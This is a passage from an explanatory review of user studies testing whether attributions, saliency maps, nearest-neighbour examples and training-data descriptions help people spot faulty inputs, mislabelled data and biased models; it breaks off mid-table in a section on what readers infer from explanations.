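The researchers see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine despite evidence that it is wrong. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is consistent with this bias but doesn't prove it. If explanations had led many more people to accept wrong predictions, accuracy should have fallen, but it did not fall significantly.

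The study's participants were in some ways the opposite of caseworkers. Only five were professional fraud analysts. Two thirds had used or studied Shapley explanations before, and most said they lacked knowledge of the subjects they were judging. They had no caller or client to consult, and could inspect only the raw values the model had used. The researchers planted no input errors, and they had cleaned the home-equity loan data, which contained missing and invalid entries, before anyone reviewed it. The results therefore show how attributions affect people who cannot check a file against another source.

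### What caseworkers know and applicants do not

None of these studies measured how often professionals who see attributions catch wrong inputs. Only the Allegheny County study directly concerns known input errors, and its workers saw no attributions. The screeners and counsellors who did see attributions had no known errors to find, apart from the accidental contradictions in Sibyl.

Caseworkers handle many cases, so they can recognize an unusual file more easily than a loan applicant can. They can also search records that applicants never see, whereas participants in the UK credit experiment depended on the profile the researchers gave them.

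But caseworkers usually check one record against another, and both may contain the same mistake. In Allegheny, the error arose between the database and the model, so the database was a reliable check. If a clerk had instead attached another man's conviction to a father's record, the score would have been wrong and the worker would have seen the same conviction in the database. The father would know it wasn't his, but he may never get the chance to say so because, as Grimon and Mills note of the Colorado system, families often don't learn of a report that the county decides not to investigate.

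The employment service came closest to combining the two kinds of knowledge. People usually registered in person and gave their details to the counsellor who then ran the model. A counsellor who doubted an entry could have asked the person about it right then, instead of guessing from an attribution bar.

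## Image and text experiments: odd inputs, wrong predictions and mislabelled data

In experiments with images and text, users can see the model's whole input without an explanation, and they can sometimes tell without one that a prediction is wrong. Someone looking at a photograph of a bird, for example, may know what kind of bird it is. A counsellor at the employment service, by contrast, had to ask a client whether the degree on file was real.

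### What highlighting adds to a picture

In the UK credit experiment, every explanation included the lender's figures, which participants could not otherwise have seen. A saliency map shows which parts of the input affected the prediction, but nothing new about the input itself.

The simplest map, the gradient, measures how much the prediction would change if each pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many copies of the picture, each with random noise added. Integrated gradients starts from a reference picture and gives each pixel

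attribution = (pixel value − reference value) × average slope of the model between the two pictures

Developers often use an all-black picture as the reference, which gives any black pixel an attribution of exactly zero. If a corner of a photograph failed to load and the software left it black, the map would highlight nothing there, just as Applicant B's filled-in income had no bar, although anyone could see the black corner in the photograph itself.

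### Four planted faults

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) introduced four faults into image classifiers and compared the resulting saliency maps to find out which faults the maps can expose. They grouped the faults by whether they occur in the training data, the model, or the images given to the trained model.

| Fault | What the researchers did | What the maps showed |
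|---|---|---|
| Spurious background (training data) | Placed every bird against sky and every dog in a bamboo forest | Every method gave weight to the background |
| Mislabelled examples (training data) | Swapped the labels of 10% of the training pictures | Maps looked much the same with right and wrong labels |
| Contaminated model | Reset the model's weights to random values, layer by layer | Several methods kept producing nearly the same map |
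| Out-of-distribution input | Gave pictures of clothing to models trained on other things | Maps often looked like those of a suitable model |

Of the four faults, only the out-of-distribution picture is an input problem for the person using the model. The other three are in the model or enter it through training, as the false ages in the census data did.

The maps did best on the spurious background. The model had learned the backgrounds so well that it classified empty skies as "bird" and empty bamboo forests as "dog" with 97% accuracy. The researchers scored how similar two maps were on a scale where identical maps score 1 and two random images score near 0. All 15 methods, including LIME and SHAP, scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against a reference map made from the background alone.

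On images of clothing, the gradient map from a model trained on handwritten digits had a resemblance of 0.70 to the map from a model trained on clothing, but their pixel rankings were almost uncorrelated (about 0.001). A person would see two similar pictures, though a computer could easily tell them apart. In practice, the person would have only one map, with no map from a suitable model to compare it with.

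### Fifty-four testers of a dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sold a classifier of ten dog breeds. The testers saw photographs, each with the predicted breed and a saliency map, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The researchers had recruited them through a university mailing list, and more than 80% had some experience of machine learning, so few were non-experts.

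The testers gave the model without defects a median rating of 4 with gradient and SmoothGrad maps and 3 with integrated gradients. They firmly rejected models with reset weights or scrambled training labels, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. They also rejected the model when it was shown out-of-distribution dogs. It had never learned these breeds and so misnamed them, and the testers noticed the problem with the inputs from those wrong predictions. Someone who can't tell the breeds apart would not have had that clue, and the researchers acknowledge that people might behave differently in a field they don't know.

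Maps had the most to contribute in the spurious-background condition, because the researchers tested this model on dogs with the same backgrounds it had trained on, so its predictions were presumably right. Most testers said the map had not highlighted the part of the picture they expected, and the median rating fell to 2 with gradient and SmoothGrad maps, though it stayed at 3 with integrated gradients. The researchers stress that some people still recommended the model. This looks like a partial success for attribution, but we can't be sure, because everyone saw a map in every condition, and an odd picture, such as a Newfoundland pasted onto sand dunes, might have aroused suspicion by itself.

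### A wrong label has no pixels

A label is the recorded outcome of a training example, such as "dog" for a picture of a dog. LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods compute a map from the model and the picture, without using the training label. A wrong label can therefore change the map only by changing the model, and one label among 8,600 training pictures changes the model very little. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this by comparing maps of the same training picture from a model trained with its correct label and a model trained with the wrong one. For every method, the similarity between the two maps was between 0.73 and 0.99.

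The human study doesn't show whether people would notice realistic mislabelling. The researchers had randomized all the training labels for the model that testers judged, and its predictions were so bad that testers could tell something was wrong from those alone, without an attribution map. With 10% of labels wrong, the birds-and-dogs model still classified 88% of new pictures correctly, compared with 94% when its labels were right.

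Only 90% of the training labels were correct, but the predictions of the model trained on them matched about 93%, so it must have reproduced at least three in ten of the wrong labels. Listing the training pictures whose labels differ from the model's predictions is an obvious way to search for wrong labels, but it would miss these.

Influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a prediction, can also help find mislabelled data. A mislabelled picture tends to have a large influence on the model's prediction for that same picture, because few others support its label. When Adebayo and colleagues ranked the training pictures by this self-influence, finding a mislabelled one required checking 11% of the set on average, compared with about 50% in random order and about 5% with a perfect ranking. The test covered only 50 mislabelled pictures, and the researchers call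 for much more work before anyone relies on the method. It also requires the training data, which customers do not have, so only developers can use it.

### A fault the user doesn't expect

The testers who saw a highlighted bamboo forest could tell that it was irrelevant to a dog's breed. In a follow-up study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when users have no particular fault in mind. In one set-up, every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty carried a hospital's tag, and the model learned to rely on the tag instead of the bones. Other models learned to rely on stripes or a blurred background.

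If an engineer already suspected the tag and chose X-rays that had one, the maps highlighted it. On X-rays without a tag, the researchers found no dependable sign that the model was faulty. No method reliably revealed the blur, even in pictures that contained it.

The maps also raised false alarms. Their similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81 when the model relied on the tag, but still 0.46 to 0.61 when the model ignored it. A radiographer who saw the tag highlighted might therefore have a good X-ray retaken.

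*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this, arguing that some explanation methods may be effective for unknown signals. But it evaluates the methods rather than people's use of them, and people can overlook information in an explanation, as the crowd workers in the missing-values study did.

In the follow-up study, 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model, rated a dog classifier from 1 to 5. One group was told about possible spurious signals. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw the most influential training pictures, and some saw scores for how strongly the prediction depended on named concepts. A control group saw only predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

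| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective without a warning, because no group clearly rejected the flawed model. That is fair if the aim is to keep such a model off the market. But people without an explanation rated the flawed model as highly as the sound one, while those who saw maps rated it a point lower. The maps seem to have made people doubt the flawed model, but not enough to reject it. The training pictures made unwarned people more cautious about both models, which did not help them tell the two apart. Medians on a five-point scale are crude, though, and the warned control group even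 preferred the flawed model.

### Is it a lorikeet?

Unlike these studies, *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared highlighting with examples on the everyday task of judging a single prediction. Each of the 320 lay participants saw a picture, the classifier's label and a confidence score, and decided whether the label was right. Half judged pictures from ImageNet, which covers 1,000 kinds of animals and objects, and half judged pictures of 120 dog breeds.

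A third of the pictures were ordinary ones that the classifier had labelled correctly, and another third were ordinary ones it had labelled wrongly. The rest were adversarial: the researchers had changed the pixels very slightly to make the classifier fail. They assumed the changes were too small to affect people's judgement. An adversarial picture is an almost pure example of an input problem, because its recorded pixel values differ from the true ones and that difference causes the error.

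Some participants also saw a heatmap from one of two attribution methods, GradCAM or Extremal Perturbation. Others saw a heatmap from separate software that finds the main object in a picture without using the classifier. Another group saw nearest neighbours, the three training pictures of the predicted class most similar to the input in the classifier's internal representation.

| Shown with the label and confidence | Correct answers, ImageNet | Correct answers, dog breeds |
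|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Main-object heatmap | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, nearest neighbours did significantly better than GradCAM and the main-object heatmap, which is made without the classifier. The three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly from one another. If the main-object heatmap helps people as much as one that describes the classifier, users may gain little from learning which parts of an image the model used. Nguyen and colleagues observe that heatmaps often highlight the main object whether the label is right or wrong.

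In one example, the classifier labelled a bee-eater a lorikeet. The GradCAM heatmap highlighted the bird, as we would expect if the label were correct. The three nearest neighbours were real lorikeets, with a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacks, so a person who had never heard of either bird could see the mismatch. Everyone in the study saw three random training pictures of the predicted class before each question, so the benefit of the neighbours must have come from a better choice of pictures or from having them next to the input.

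On the dog-breed task, people who saw either nearest neighbours or Extremal Perturbation were significantly less accurate than those who saw only the label and confidence. No group did well. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, so a participant who rejected every label would have scored about 67%.

The ranking changes if one weights the results by how often each type of ordinary picture occurs in the original collections, where most labels are right. On ImageNet, the classifier alone would be right 80.8% of the time if it accepted its own label whenever its confidence passed a threshold. People with only the confidence score reached 84.8%, and people with heatmaps reached up to 88.8%. For dog breeds, the classifier alone scored 81.1%. People with nearest neighbours reached 82.9%, but all those with only a confidence score or with a heatmap did worse than the classifier.

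The change probably occurred because explanations made people more inclined to accept a label. Nguyen and colleagues found this tendency for every kind of explanation except the main-object heatmap. Because accepting more labels helps when most are right but does harm when most are wrong, the heatmaps' good results on ordinary ImageNet pictures are weak evidence that heatmaps help people find errors.

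On the adversarial pictures alone, participants shown nearest neighbours caught 75% of the wrong labels on ImageNet, about four percentage points more than those shown only the confidence score. On dog breeds, the confidence score alone worked best. The model labelled an altered picture of a Bernese mountain dog as a Gordon setter, and to most laypeople the neighbours looked like the same dog. Nobody asked participants whether a picture had been tampered with, and those who rejected a label could not tell tampering from an ordinary mistake. The difference matters because a clean copy of the picture would fix an error caused by tampering but not an ordinary mistake.

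The researchers repeated the ImageNet test with 11 machine-learning experts. The six who saw nearest neighbours averaged 76.7%, and the five who saw GradCAM heatmaps averaged 68.0%. The groups are tiny, but the results suggest that laypeople's trouble with heatmaps isn't just due to a lack of training.

Nguyen and colleagues looked at the ImageNet pictures on which the classifier was unsure and participants shown nearest neighbours gave answers that counted as wrong. About 63% of these pictures had debatable labels in ImageNet itself, so some of the participants' answers may have been more accurate than the labels.

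### Maps of the wrong model

*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) tested whether people use saliency maps to judge a model's predictions. If they do, a map that highlights the wall behind a face should make them trust the prediction less. In the experiment, 1,058 crowd workers guessed people's ages from photographs, most of them after seeing a model's prediction. Some of these also saw a genuine saliency map, which tended to highlight the eyes and the lines of the face. Others saw a faulty map, which either came from a second model that had learned to rely on backgrounds or consisted of random blobs around the edge of the picture.

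Without help, people were wrong by 10.0 years on average. Seeing the prediction alone reduced this error to 8.4 years. The error was 8.0 years when a genuine map was added, 8.5 with a background map and 8.7 with a random map, and none of these differed significantly from the error with the prediction alone.

The researchers measured trust by how close people's guesses were to the model's. Faulty maps did not significantly reduce trust, even for photographs on which the model was badly wrong, though the data are consistent with a reduction of up to 1.5 years. People rated how reasonable the explanations seemed, giving the genuine maps 5.4 out of 7 and the random ones 4.7. One participant noticed that the model had done a poor job recognizing the face, but wrote that "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it".

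This participant responded reasonably. Every prediction in the experiment came from the good model, so the faulty maps didn't describe the model that made the predictions, and ignoring them did no harm. The experiment shows that people will overlook an odd map when the answer is plausible, but not how they would respond if the map accompanied a bad prediction. A user who overlooked a map centred on the wall could still miss a real input problem, such as software that had cropped the photograph in the wrong place.

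Results for text are similar. In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) gave people advice from an unreliable model and had them predict whether most readers would find a social media post toxic. Attributions had no significant effect on people's accuracy or on their agreement with the model, but they made the task less tiring and somewhat changed which mistakes people made. Perhaps we should expect attributions to save effort rather than improve accuracy here, because people who read a short post in full have already seen every word the model could highlight.

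A saliency map may be more useful as a check on another explanation. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 healthcare practitioners examined chest X-rays with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. When the AI explained its advice in writing, they relied on it too much. Adding a saliency map to the text reduced this overreliance. This may be because the practitioners, who knew how to read X-rays, could compare the highlighted region with the written explanation.

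### Mushrooms

In an earlier experiment on mushroom picking, which used photographs, Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues (*Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*) found that people who saw explanations made better decisions than people who did not, and that their trust matched the AI's reliability more closely. Knowing more about mushrooms or about AI made no detectable difference. The explanations combined attributions with examples, so either could have caused the improvements.

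*Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (2024) assigned 501 participants to different explanations of a network's mushroom classifications, including GradCAM maps, nearest-neighbour examples and lists of concepts that the network had picked up. Examples improved decisions the most overall, and GradCAM was less useful than its popularity would suggest. The effects varied a good deal between mushrooms, so examples won't necessarily help with any given one. Explanations of every kind worked best when they revealed a reason to doubt a wrong classification or to trust a right one.

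### Typical examples and unfamiliar numerals

Nearest neighbours failed on dog breeds because participants could not see the relevant difference. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tried to solve this by choosing examples differently. Their 98 participants judged a model's 36 classifications, half of them wrong, of handwritten numerals in Kannada, a southern Indian script that the researchers expected them not to know. One group saw ordinary nearest neighbours, and the other saw training examples typical of the predicted numeral.

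To find typical examples, the researchers first build a prototype of each numeral by taking the median of every pixel across the training images. They use LIME, together with a method that measures a feature's importance across many images, to mark the regions that matter most for that numeral. For each training image they then compute

distance = Σ (image − prototype)², counted over the marked regions

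and display the three images with the smallest distance. The numeral under examination does not appear in this formula. If the software ranks all the training images of a class in this way, everything that the model reads as a four will come with the same three fours.

Participants who saw typical examples rated wrong readings at 2.49 on a five-point scale of correctness, compared with 2.83 for those who saw ordinary neighbours. The two groups rated correct readings almost equally, at 4.33 and 4.35, so the first group had not just become more suspicious in general. The first group also judged 70% of the readings correctly, compared with 65% for the second, and took about 13 seconds per reading instead of 16. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the system or how helpful they found the examples.

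The improvement makes sense if ordinary neighbours can make an error harder to see. When the model misclassifies a badly written seven as a four, the nearest fours will also be badly written and look rather like the seven. A typical four looks clearly different. The experiment had no group that saw saliency maps and no group without explanations, so it cannot show that examples help more than attributions. It does suggest a different use for attributions, since the software used them to choose the examples and did not show them to participants.

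### Which faults examples expose

The best evidence that examples help more than attributions comes from wrong predictions about things a layperson can compare by eye. Nguyen and colleagues found an advantage of two to four percentage points on ImageNet, and the mushroom experiment also favoured examples. For adversarial pictures, examples help more only when the predicted class looks different from the real one, as a lorikeet does from a bee-eater.

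A spurious background is harder to spot from training examples. If every beagle in the training data stands in a canyon, the nearest neighbours of a beagle in a canyon will be more beagles in canyons, which will probably reassure the user. A saliency map that highlights the rocks is a better clue. The ratings in the 2022 follow-up are consistent with this: saliency maps lowered people's opinion of only the flawed model, while influential training pictures lowered their opinion of both models.

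For finding mislabelled data, a set of neighbours has the advantage over a saliency map of showing training pictures with their labels, though none of these studies tested this on users. If one of the three "lorikeets" is plainly a bee-eater, an attentive layperson could report a fault in the training data. She would need to see that picture, though, and a method that selects typical lorikeets will tend to leave it out.

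## Biased inputs and biased training data

A layperson who spots a bee-eater among three "lorikeets" has found one faulty training example. Bias is harder to find this way because a single record rarely shows it. The word "bias" also covers faults with different causes. A model may directly use a protected attribute such as sex or race, or it may use a proxy, a seemingly neutral feature that stands in for the protected attribute. Records that were gathered unevenly may also misrepresent one group or contain too little about it.

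Only uneven records are a fault in the information itself. If a file correctly lists an applicant as a woman and the model lowers her score because of it, the fault is in the decision logic. The same is true when the model relies on a proxy. Uneven records in the applicant's own file are an input problem, like the tenants' debt collections in the loan example. In the training data, they distort the rule the model learns, as the false ages in the census data did.

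### The same lender with each kind of bias

Suppose a lender has equal numbers of men and women among its applicants and scores them with a linear model that takes 10 points off for being a woman. The formula for a linear model then gives every woman a bar of −10 × (1 − 0.5) = −5 and every man a bar of +5. A woman who sees a negative bar labelled "sex" needs no other information to object.

Suppose the lender deletes sex from its records, and the model instead takes off 10 points for having attended a women's college. A fifth of the women and none of the men attended one, or 10% of all applicants. These women get a bar of −10 × (1 − 0.1) = −9, labelled "college", and everyone else gets +1. Women still score 2 points less than men on average, but no chart has a bar for sex, and four women in five have the same small positive bar as the men. The other women's charts contain a clue, but only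 for a reader who knows that the college admits only women and makes the connection.

For uneven training data, suppose that a career break is a sign of missed payments in men, worth −10 points, and means nothing in women. Nine tenths of the lender's past customers were men, and both sexes took breaks equally often. A model that doesn't know anyone's sex will learn a weight of

0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 0 = −9

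and apply it to everybody. A woman who took a break gets a long negative bar that looks like ordinary caution. She would get exactly the same bar if breaks really were worth −9 in both sexes and the lender had learned this from equal numbers of each. The attribution therefore can't distinguish a sound rule from one that the lender learned almost entirely from men.

### When sex is on the list

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, recruited 818 people online to study open use of a protected attribute. About three quarters knew nothing about machine learning or called themselves beginners. Participants judged a model that used age, education, occupation, weekly working hours and sex to recommend whether to grant loans. In a test, it recommended loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women. Each participant saw explanations for three men, three women,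 and another man and woman whose features differed only in sex and who received different recommendations.

In the first part of the study, 438 of the participants each saw one of six displays. Four showed attributions: two SHAP charts, a LIME chart and a coloured table from a program called ELI5. The other two were ceteris-paribus profiles, which graph how the prediction would change if one feature changed, and Anchors, which give a rule that is nearly always enough to produce the prediction. The researchers standardized the size and order of the features' contributions, so the study compares how explanations are displayed rather than how they are computed.

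After each explanation, participants answered comprehension questions, such as which feature mattered most and which ones pushed towards a refusal. They also rated their trust in the model and answered four yes-or-no questions about bias. The table gives the average total scores.

| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME chart | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall chart | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
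| SHAP force chart | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 table | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People understood the attributions much better than the other two displays, though this is partly because of the questions they were asked. An attribution directly shows the answer to "which feature mattered most", but the researchers acknowledge that a ceteris-paribus profile was not designed to show it.

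People who understood more tended to trust the model less. The correlation was −0.28, so comprehension accounted for about 8% of the variation in trust. A statistical analysis suggested that perceived bias explained this relationship. Each extra point of comprehension was associated with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias with 2.35 fewer points of trust, for a loss of about 0.63 points of trust per point of comprehension. Among people who perceived the same amount of bias, comprehension was almost unrelated to trust. The loss of trust was reasonable, because the model recommended loans for so few women.

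Kaufman and colleagues ran three further comparisons to find out whether these relations were causal. The next table shows the differences, measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| What the researchers changed | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added explicit effects to the ceteris-paribus profiles | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
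| Replaced the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Showed the biased model in a more complicated display instead of a simpler one | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The fairer model had to recommend loans at nearly equal rates for men and women and for older and younger people, which lowered its accuracy from 81.4% to 79.0%. Participants noticed that it was fairer and trusted it more, so they were not suspicious of everything. But people who could call up extra graphs perceived less bias and trusted the model more than people who saw a stripped-down chart, even though the model was equally biased in both displays. A designer could therefore reduce suspicion without showing any false numbers. Developers can also build a model whose attributions conceal its reliance on a protected feature.

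The measure of perceived bias was rather broad. Two of its four questions were about whether the model used all the features it should and no unnecessary ones. Someone who thought a lender should ask about existing debts would have scored as perceiving bias, whatever they thought about the treatment of women. The researchers also suspect that the word "sex" in the list may have primed people, and some participants called even the fairer model discriminatory because it listed sex and age. The study doesn't show whether participants would have found a bias that had no such label.

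Participants' own interests affected their trust and perception of bias more than the display did. When they expected the model to give them a loan, or thought it would be right to refuse them, they trusted it more (by 1.26 standard deviations) and perceived less bias (by 0.98). If applicants behave the same way, those favoured by a biased model will seldom report the bias, however clear their charts are.

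### When a college stands in for sex

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, compared an open bias with a proxy, much as the example of the invented lender does. They took real loan records from Prosper, an American lending website, and gave each borrower an invented gender, assigned so that women repaid late more often than men. One model used this gender, and another instead used an invented university, with women's colleges among the possible values. The 350 participants predicted whether applicants would repay on time. All saw the model's prediction, and some also saw a bar chart of each feature's contribution.

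In every round of ten applicants, the model predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women. The researchers measured fairness by

parity = share of women accepted / share of men accepted

which for the model is 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67. American anti-discrimination law treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. A participant could have brought the ratio to 1 by accepting one more woman.

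People who saw the bars were more likely to recognize that the model was unfair when it used gender, but the bars made no significant difference to how fair people thought it was when it used the university. We would expect this from the arithmetic of the two charts. More surprisingly, in both versions, people who saw the bars accepted fewer women and made less equal decisions than people who saw only the prediction. This was true even of those who saw the gender bar, although they were better at recognizing the bias.

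Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may help people rationalize an unfair prediction, but the task itself could be a simpler reason. Participants were asked who would repay, not who deserved a loan, and the researchers had arranged the records so that women repaid late more often. A participant who treated the gender bar as information about risk was answering the question, and the bars did increase accuracy. If a lender had acted on her answers, the result would have been just as discriminatory, but we can't conclude that she misunderstood the chart.

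Before a second round, the researchers told everyone about the 80% rule and that the model had failed it. Some of those with the university model also saw a diagram of how strongly each college was associated with men or women. This full disclosure led more of the people without bars to call the model unfair, but it didn't significantly change their decisions. For people with bars, disclosure improved awareness of the proxy and made their decisions more equal. It helped even when the researchers had only told them that models can discriminate through proxies, such as postcode for race. It makes sense that the bars and disclosure worked better together, because the bars show that the university counted and the disclosure explains why that might matter.

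The improvement may have come partly from participants doing what seemed expected of them. They had just learned that the model broke a legal standard, and an obvious response was to accept a few more women, whether or not they had worked out which ones the model had misjudged. In the version with the gender bar, for example, disclosure led participants to accept more women who would repay and more who would not, and their overall accuracy stayed about the same.

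### Explanation styles and fairness judgements

An attribution can also reveal a bias without showing which decisions it changed. Suppose a model that predicts reoffending adds 4 points to the risk score of every Black defendant and labels anyone who scores 50 or more as high risk. One Black defendant scores 52 and another scores 70. The attribution chart shows the same bar for race in both cases, but race changed the label only for the first defendant, who would otherwise have scored 48.

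Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, tested whether different explanations expose different kinds of unfairness. They asked 160 people to judge how fair a model's predictions of reoffending were. Some saw a model trained on the raw data, and others saw one trained on data that the researchers had processed to reduce racial bias. Each person saw one of four styles of explanation:

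- Input influence lists how strongly each feature affects the model's predictions, so it is the closest to a feature attribution.
- Sensitivity describes what would have to be different about the defendant for the prediction to change.
- The demographic style gives the outcomes of people in the same categories, such as the same age group or race.
- The case-based style presents a similar person from the training data.

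The input influence and demographic styles describe the model or its data as a whole, and they were better at exposing unfairness throughout the model. They also made people more confident that they understood the model and generally more inclined to think it fair. Styles that focus on the individual were better at exposing unfair differences between cases. Sensitivity is especially suited to this because it can show that the defendant with 52 points would have had a different prediction if he had been white.

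The participants' comments are more informative than their ratings about whether explanations help people find bad data. Nearly all the doubts about the data came from participants who had seen the demographic or case-based style, the two that show users something about other people's records. Participants who saw a list of influences could object that the model used race, but the list included nothing that might prompt them to ask who was in the data. The comments don't show that the doubts were well founded, and someone may distrust a single comparison case just because it is one person.

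People's earlier views also affected their response. Someone who believes that an algorithm should never consider race will react differently to seeing "race" on a chart than someone who thinks it is a legitimate predictor. Dodge and colleagues therefore recommend adapting explanations to the person. In practice, however, people who object less to the use of race might then get the explanation least likely to make them question it.

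### Telling people about the training data

The most direct way to help people find uneven training data is to describe the data to them. Anik designed explanations that do this without mentioning features or individual decisions, first in the master's thesis *Data-Centric Explanations* (2020) and then, with Bunt, in a 2021 paper with the same main title. The data-centric table in the UK credit experiment instead described the applicant's own file.

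Their explanation is a page of questions and answers, based on the documentation that some researchers publish with their datasets. It covers how people collected and labelled the data, the demographics of the people in it, suitable uses, known problems, and general facts. For a system that recognizes facial expressions, users could read how many photographs the dataset contained, how many people they showed, and that an operator had labelled each expression by looking at the face and its context. Bar graphs showed the distribution of characteristics such as gender and race.

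In a first round of interviews, 9 of the 17 participants didn't know machine learning could have fairness problems. One thought a computer program should be fair because computers are accurate. All 17 liked the idea of learning about the training data. One of the two machine-learning experts among them worried that the public would not understand this information, and that a section on known problems would make people complain whether or not the system was fair.

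The main study had 27 participants, ten of whom had no background in computing or engineering. All 27 read descriptions of four systems and the data behind each. The descriptions of the facial-expression system and a system that recommended bail decisions contained obvious red flags, including small samples, unbalanced demographics and known problems. The other two, for university admissions and speaker recognition, described fairly balanced data. The table shows the median ratings.

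| Rating and possible range | Balanced data | Data with red flags |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system (6–42) | 31.0 | 26.5 |
| Fairness of the system (4–28) | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| Fairness of the training (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Comfort with the system (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Explanation gave an idea of the data (1–7) | 6.0 | 6.0 |

All the differences except the last are statistically significant. Machine-learning experts and beginners did not differ significantly in their ratings, but with about nine people in each group, the study could have detected only a large difference. Two thirds of the participants named the demographic information as the most influential part. A beginner said the graphs let you "immediately spot" whether the data was mainly about white people, men or one country. Another participant said the systems' results would have seemed more reliable without the explanations.

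This is encouraging, because the participants noticed a property of the training data that no attribution could have shown them. But we can't tell from the study how much of the change in ratings came from the data descriptions. The descriptions always included red flags for the bail and facial-expression systems and balanced data for the other two. People may dislike the idea of a computer recommending who stays in jail, whatever data it was trained on. Nobody rated the systems without an explanation, so there is no baseline for measuring that dislike. The researchers could have separated the two influences by giving half the participants a balanced description of the bail data.

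The ratings are also self-reports about imaginary systems, as Anik and Bunt acknowledge. Participants said that the explanations helped them judge fairness, but they never had to use one to decide whether a particular prediction was wrong. Five of the 27 gave the mere presence of an explanation as a reason for greater trust. An organization could gain that trust by publishing a description of very bad data, if people didn't read far enough to notice the problems.

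A careful reader could still draw the wrong conclusion from balanced demographics. One participant wanted equal numbers of men and women in the training data. If the invented lender's model had been trained on equal numbers, it would take off 5 points for a career break, which is still too many for women and now too few for men. Users also can't tell from equal numbers whether the records are correct. If police stop one group more often for the same behaviour, a dataset with the same number of people from each group will still list more offences for that group. To learn about this kind of error, users need the part of the explanation on how the data was collected, which 14 of the 27 participants singled out as important.

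Six participants thought that information about the data was not enough to judge fairness. Three of them, all experts, wanted to know which factors had affected the decision. Attributions provide this information, and the experiment with women's colleges suggests that the three experts were right to want it.

### Whether users know what a model learned from

Outside such studies, users rarely receive this information, and it isn't clear that they would look for it. In *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations*, Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning in fields such as health care and recruitment. Four of them used models but did not build them, and two of those four, who used chatbots in human resources, did not know what data the developers had trained them on. A doctor who used a model for diagnosis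 was curious about its training data but called looking into it a "luxury" that takes time. The doctor would have had little time for any explanation and thought a back-and-forth exchange with the system "absolutely unrealistic".

Four people from the researchers' own contacts can't represent users in general, but the doctor's answer is a useful check on the data-centric study. Participants in that study all wanted explanations for systems with serious consequences, and they had about half an hour to read four explanations and fill in the questionnaires. Diagnosis also has serious consequences, but a doctor with patients waiting may not read a page about where the scans came from.

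The developers in the same interviews knew a great deal about faults in their data, including missing values, wrong labels, outdated records and dates that software had read as ordinary numbers. Most of them spent much of their time on such problems. They also depended on users to report wrong results, because they often lacked the knowledge to recognize these themselves. But the doctor said that commercial products often have no channel for such reports, and that users mostly raise concerns only after several faults have accumulated. Users might therefore never report a bias that makes each decision only slightly worse for one group.

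## What users read into an explanation, and what they skip

Sometimes a relevant fact is missing from a model's inputs, and users can report this only if they notice it. In the loan example, C's guarantor has no bar because the model never received that fact. To object, C would have to realise that the chart covers only the model's inputs and that the guarantee isn't one of them. Researchers have studied the simpler question of whether people can tell what an explanation doesn't contain.

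### Questions a chart cannot answer

Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2025), distinguish explicated information, which a reader can get from an explanation, from unspecified information, which the explanation does not provide but a reader may think it does. They tested 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Participants saw four explanations of models that predicted disease risk from measurements such as glucose, age and body mass index (BMI). One was a feature-importance chart, which ranked the features for the model as a whole. Unlike a SHAP chart, it did not describe a particular person or use positive and negative signs.

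Each explanation came with two statements, which participants marked as true, false or impossible to infer from the explanation. For the importance chart, one statement might be that glucose was the most important factor, which anyone could check by finding the longest bar. The other might be that a higher BMI and insulin level would raise the predicted risk. The correct answer to that one was "cannot infer", because the chart showed how much each factor mattered but not whether it raised or lowered the risk.

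| Explanation | Correct on explicated information | Correct on unspecified information |
|---|---|---|
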